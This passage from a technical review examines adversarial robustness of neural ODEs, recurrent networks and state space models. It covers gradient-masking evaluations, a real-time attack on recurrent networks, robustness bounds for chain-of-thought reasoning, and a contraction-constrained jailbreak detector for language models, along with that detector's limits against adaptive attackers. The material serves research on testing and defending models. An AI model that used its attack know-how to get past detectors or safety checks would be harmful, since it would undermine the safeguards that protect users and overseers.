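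The constraint made little difference in practice. On CIFAR-10, under the weaker of two projected-gradient attacks, Ortho-ODE had an accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 50.3% for TisODE and 49.2% for an ordinary neural ODE. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 11.4%, lower than that of both other models. Ortho-ODE was also the slowest method in the comparison, and Purohit acknowledges that it does not clearly outperform TisODE.

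The theory suggests two possible reasons. First, orthogonal layers limit the size of f's response but not its direction, so f may still push solutions apart. Second, Purohit assumes that the features of the clean and the altered image start close together. The ordinary layers that compute those features are unconstrained, so an attacker can create a large gap between them before they reach the differential equation.

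### Training on Lyapunov exponents

The bounds above cover the worst case over all inputs. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures the growth at one input:

λ(x₀) = (1/T)·ln‖∂x(T)/∂x(0)‖

Here λ is not the penalty weight. The norm is the largest factor by which the flow stretches a very small change to x(0). If λ(x₀) = 0.3 and T = 10, that factor is e^(λ(x₀)T) = e³, or about 20.

In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) computed these exponents for small networks trained on the two-moons dataset, with T = 10. High exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary. This makes sense because the flow has to send inputs on opposite sides of the boundary to different places.

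They then penalised large exponents during training. Penalising the whole interval from 0 to 10 had almost no effect on the decision boundary, because the flow slowed down and the final layer adjusted to compensate. Penalising only the first 2 units of time widened the band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary. The computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of the interval's length, so the shorter interval takes about a twenty-fifth as much.

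Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the early penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they report no experiments with attacks and leave tests on images to future work. A wider band of low confidence could help a detector flag suspicious inputs, but it doesn't necessarily move the boundary further from the data, so the smallest change that flips a label may be just as small as before.

### Robustness or masked gradients

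A gradient-based attack can fail because the model is robust or because its gradients are useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found strong signs of gradient masking in the stabilized neural ODEs they proposed as a defence.

SONet is a network built from differential equations with skew-symmetric weights. In the linear case, these equations preserve all distances. The SOBlock variant uses such an equation only in place of the first layer of a residual network. The stability theorem requires a small positive damping term, but this term was zero in the experiments.

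In the first tests, both networks withstood projected gradient descent better than a residual network adversarially trained with the TRADES method, even though neither had any adversarial training. Huang and colleagues then tried two other attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The CW attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's, replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between class scores. SPSA estimates gradients from the scores at randomly chosen nearby points, so it needs no gradients from the model. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

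| Network | No attack | Projected gradient, 20 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4 | 61.6 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| SOBlock | 91.6 | 62.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.3 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

The CW attack fooled SOBlock on every image, so the 62.4% was an illusion.

Huang and colleagues argue that adaptive solvers disturb the gradient because their step sizes shift as the attacker changes the input. An adaptive solver computes two estimates of each step and shortens the step if they differ by more than a set tolerance. In one attack on an ordinary neural ODE with a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244. With a tolerance of 0.001, it shrank only from 0.097 to 0.094.

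Under the 20-step attack, a larger version of SOBlock had 71.2% accuracy with a solver tolerance of 0.1, 63.9% with a tolerance of 0.001, and 0% with fixed steps of size 1. An ordinary neural ODE showed the same pattern, with 42.7%, 36.2% and 0%.

The comparison with fixed steps has another possible explanation. Large fixed steps may destroy the stability of the flow, which would make the network less robust and not just easier to attack. For example, a rotation at rate 5 preserves distances exactly, but one Euler step of size 1 multiplies them by 5.1. The CW attack also computes its gradients through the adaptive solver, so shifting steps can't be the full explanation. Cross-entropy gradients that are nearly zero on confident predictions could also contribute. The CW and SPSA results show that the robustness was false, but not what hid the network's vulnerability.

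Other work on solver tolerance raises the same concern. De Marinis and colleagues describe several papers by Carrara, Caldelli and co-authors in which robustness improved when the tolerance was larger at test time than in training, but the attacker typically used the training tolerance. An attacker who knew about the change could compute gradients at the larger tolerance, or average gradients over several tolerances.

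### How later defences were tested

SODEF appeared after this objection, and Kang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four, Square, uses no gradients. When they added SODEF to a network trained with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.7% to 57.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Masking may explain part of this gain. Attacks that use gradients should normally do better than those that don't. On the original network they did, and Square, the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, was the weakest. With SODEF, Square was the strongest, reducing accuracy to 62.2%, while the gradient-based attacks left it between 64.2% and 82.9%.

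On CIFAR-100, SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.3% at T = 6 to 78.8% at T = 8. Nearly all of the change came from two gradient-based attacks, while accuracy under Square stayed at about 87%. A contracting flow could produce this increase without real robustness, because the flow shrinks the gradient exponentially as T grows.

Kang and colleagues also tested SODEF against attacks computed on an ordinary residual network. These attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 34%, compared with 55.6% under projected gradient descent on SODEF itself. The researchers mention gradient masking as a possible reason. SODEF still did better under these transferred attacks than the other neural ODEs did under direct ones, so some of its robustness may be real.

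An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. AutoAttack is strong, but it is not adaptive in this sense. Purohit used FGSM, projected gradient descent and random noise, and De Marinis and colleagues used only single-step attacks. None of these experiments includes an adaptive attack. Huang and colleagues came closest, because they chose attacks, CW and SPSA, that could get past masked gradients.

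*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) cites several newer defences, including LyaNet, FxTS-Net and FI-ODE. FI-ODE aims for certified robustness. A valid certificate also covers adaptive attacks, so masked gradients would not matter.

### Attacking a recurrent network in real time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state h, which it updates after each item. An attacker can therefore change the input while the model is still processing it. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat this as a control problem. They approximate the updates by a differential equation

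h′ = f(h, x)

where x(t) is the incoming signal. They then choose a function V(h) that falls as the hidden state approaches the region for the correct class. The attacker wants V to rise. Its rate of change is ∇V(h)·f(h, x), so at each moment the attacker moves every input coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that increases this rate:

d(t) = α·sign(the gradient of ∇V(h)·f(h, x) with respect to x)

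This attack applies FGSM to the growth rate of V instead of the loss. It needs only the current input and hidden state, so an attacker could alter live speech without knowing what comes next. Its computation grows in proportion to sequence length.

In one example, a network with two hidden units classified sine waves by frequency. With α = 0.15, the attack changed a correct answer with over 95% confidence into a wrong one with over 99% confidence. Like an ∞-curve, this attack accounts for only the current moment, but the paper also sets up an optimal control problem over the whole sequence.

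Grönwall's inequality limits the damage. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant a with respect to the hidden state and b with respect to the input, and the disturbance has length at most α. Then D′ ≤ aD + bα, and the hidden states differ by at most

bα(e^(at) − 1)/a

With a = b = 1, α = 0.1 and t = 5, the bound is 14.7. Doubling b doubles it to 29.5, but doubling a raises it to about 1,100. Deka and colleagues also conclude that the weights on the hidden state matter more than the weights on the input. Their bound has an extra constant, which relies on a step that fails when changes in different hidden units cancel in V. Applying Grönwall's inequality directly to the gap avoids this problem.

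They also use the logarithmic norm to find when the gap must grow. If J is the Jacobian of f with respect to h and μ(−J) is negative, two hidden states keep separating even after the disturbance stops. This can't continue forever in a network with bounded hidden states, so the condition can explain how a brief disturbance grows at first, but not where the network ends up.

### Chain-of-thought reasoning

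Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model this as a repeated update hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), where x represents the prompt and h₀ = 0. They assume that

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖, with γ < 1

Each step therefore shrinks the error it inherits from the previous step, but it also reads the altered prompt again and adds new error. If the prompt changes by r, repeating the inequality over K steps gives

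‖change in h_K‖ ≤ C‖r‖·(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)

As the chain grows longer, the bound approaches C‖r‖/(1 − γ). With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is ‖r‖ after one step, 1.5‖r‖ after two and 1.75‖r‖ after three, and its limit is 2‖r‖.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a changed prompt but can never eliminate it. Their formula does not support the claim that more steps reduce the effect. It includes an extra term, Aγ^K, where A is the largest ratio of the first step's error to the change in the prompt. By their definitions, A is at most C, so their bound also rises with the number of steps.

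They tested four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on many differently worded prompts for the same questions. The answers did generally become more consistent as the number of reasoning steps rose, until the variation levelled off. A rising upper bound is compatible with this, but doesn't explain it. The prompts also came from methods for improving prompts, not from an attacker.

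The bound depends mainly on the assumption that γ < 1. If γ were 1.5 and C were 1, sixteen steps could multiply the change by about 1,300. Wang and colleagues estimate γ from data, but an estimate doesn't rule out larger values on other inputs. A model also writes its reasoning in discrete tokens, so a tiny change in the probabilities can make it choose a different word, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump.

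### State space models

A state space model also reads a sequence step by step, but its basic update is linear. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies a classifier that flags toxic comments using the update

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

where uₜ is the embedding of the t-th token, the list of numbers that represents it. A linear function of the final state and input gives a score, whose sign is the prediction.

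The attacker may change every coordinate of every embedding by up to ε. Let ‖A‖∞ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. If each coordinate of the state can be off by at most rₜ, then

rₜ ≤ ‖A‖∞·rₜ₋₁ + ε‖B‖∞

When ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the error never exceeds ε‖B‖∞/(1 − ‖A‖∞), however long the text is. With ε = 0.01 and ‖B‖∞ = 1, this limit is 0.1 for ‖A‖∞ = 0.9 and 1 for ‖A‖∞ = 0.99. The range of possible scores is therefore also bounded, and if all of it lies on the correct side of zero, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

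Thapliyal added a training penalty that applies only when ‖A‖∞ exceeds 1. The share of certified examples rose from 41% to 59%.

The condition ‖A‖∞ < 1 is sufficient for certification but not necessary, although the paper describes it as the exact threshold. If A has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), then ‖A‖∞ = 2, but A² = 0, so every disturbance disappears after two steps. The paper's method of tracking a separate range for each coordinate can also fail when disturbances die out. Suppose A rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. Every disturbance dies out, yet ‖A‖∞ is 1.27 and the computed ranges grow without limit. For a linear model, we can avoid this by directly adding up each input's effect on the final score.

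Thapliyal also trained a larger detector for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. It detected 99.4% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark and 98.8% in another, neither of which it had seen in training. The proof does not cover this detector, which has two recurrent layers and a normalisation step. The main tests used fixed attack templates, and Thapliyal warns that good results on these tests don't guarantee robustness against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

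A logistic regression on the average embedding detected jailbreaks at least as well, and it is easy to certify. If no embedding coordinate changes by more than ε, neither does any coordinate of the average, so the linear score changes by at most the usual ε‖w‖₁. This limit holds for texts of any length and needs no condition on A. Thapliyal, in contrast, argues that simpler classifiers lack formal certification and that this is the state space model's advantage over them.

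Both certificates cover only small changes to the embeddings of a fixed number of tokens. Replacing a word may move its embedding much further than ε, and neither certificate covers adding a sentence, because that changes the number of tokens.
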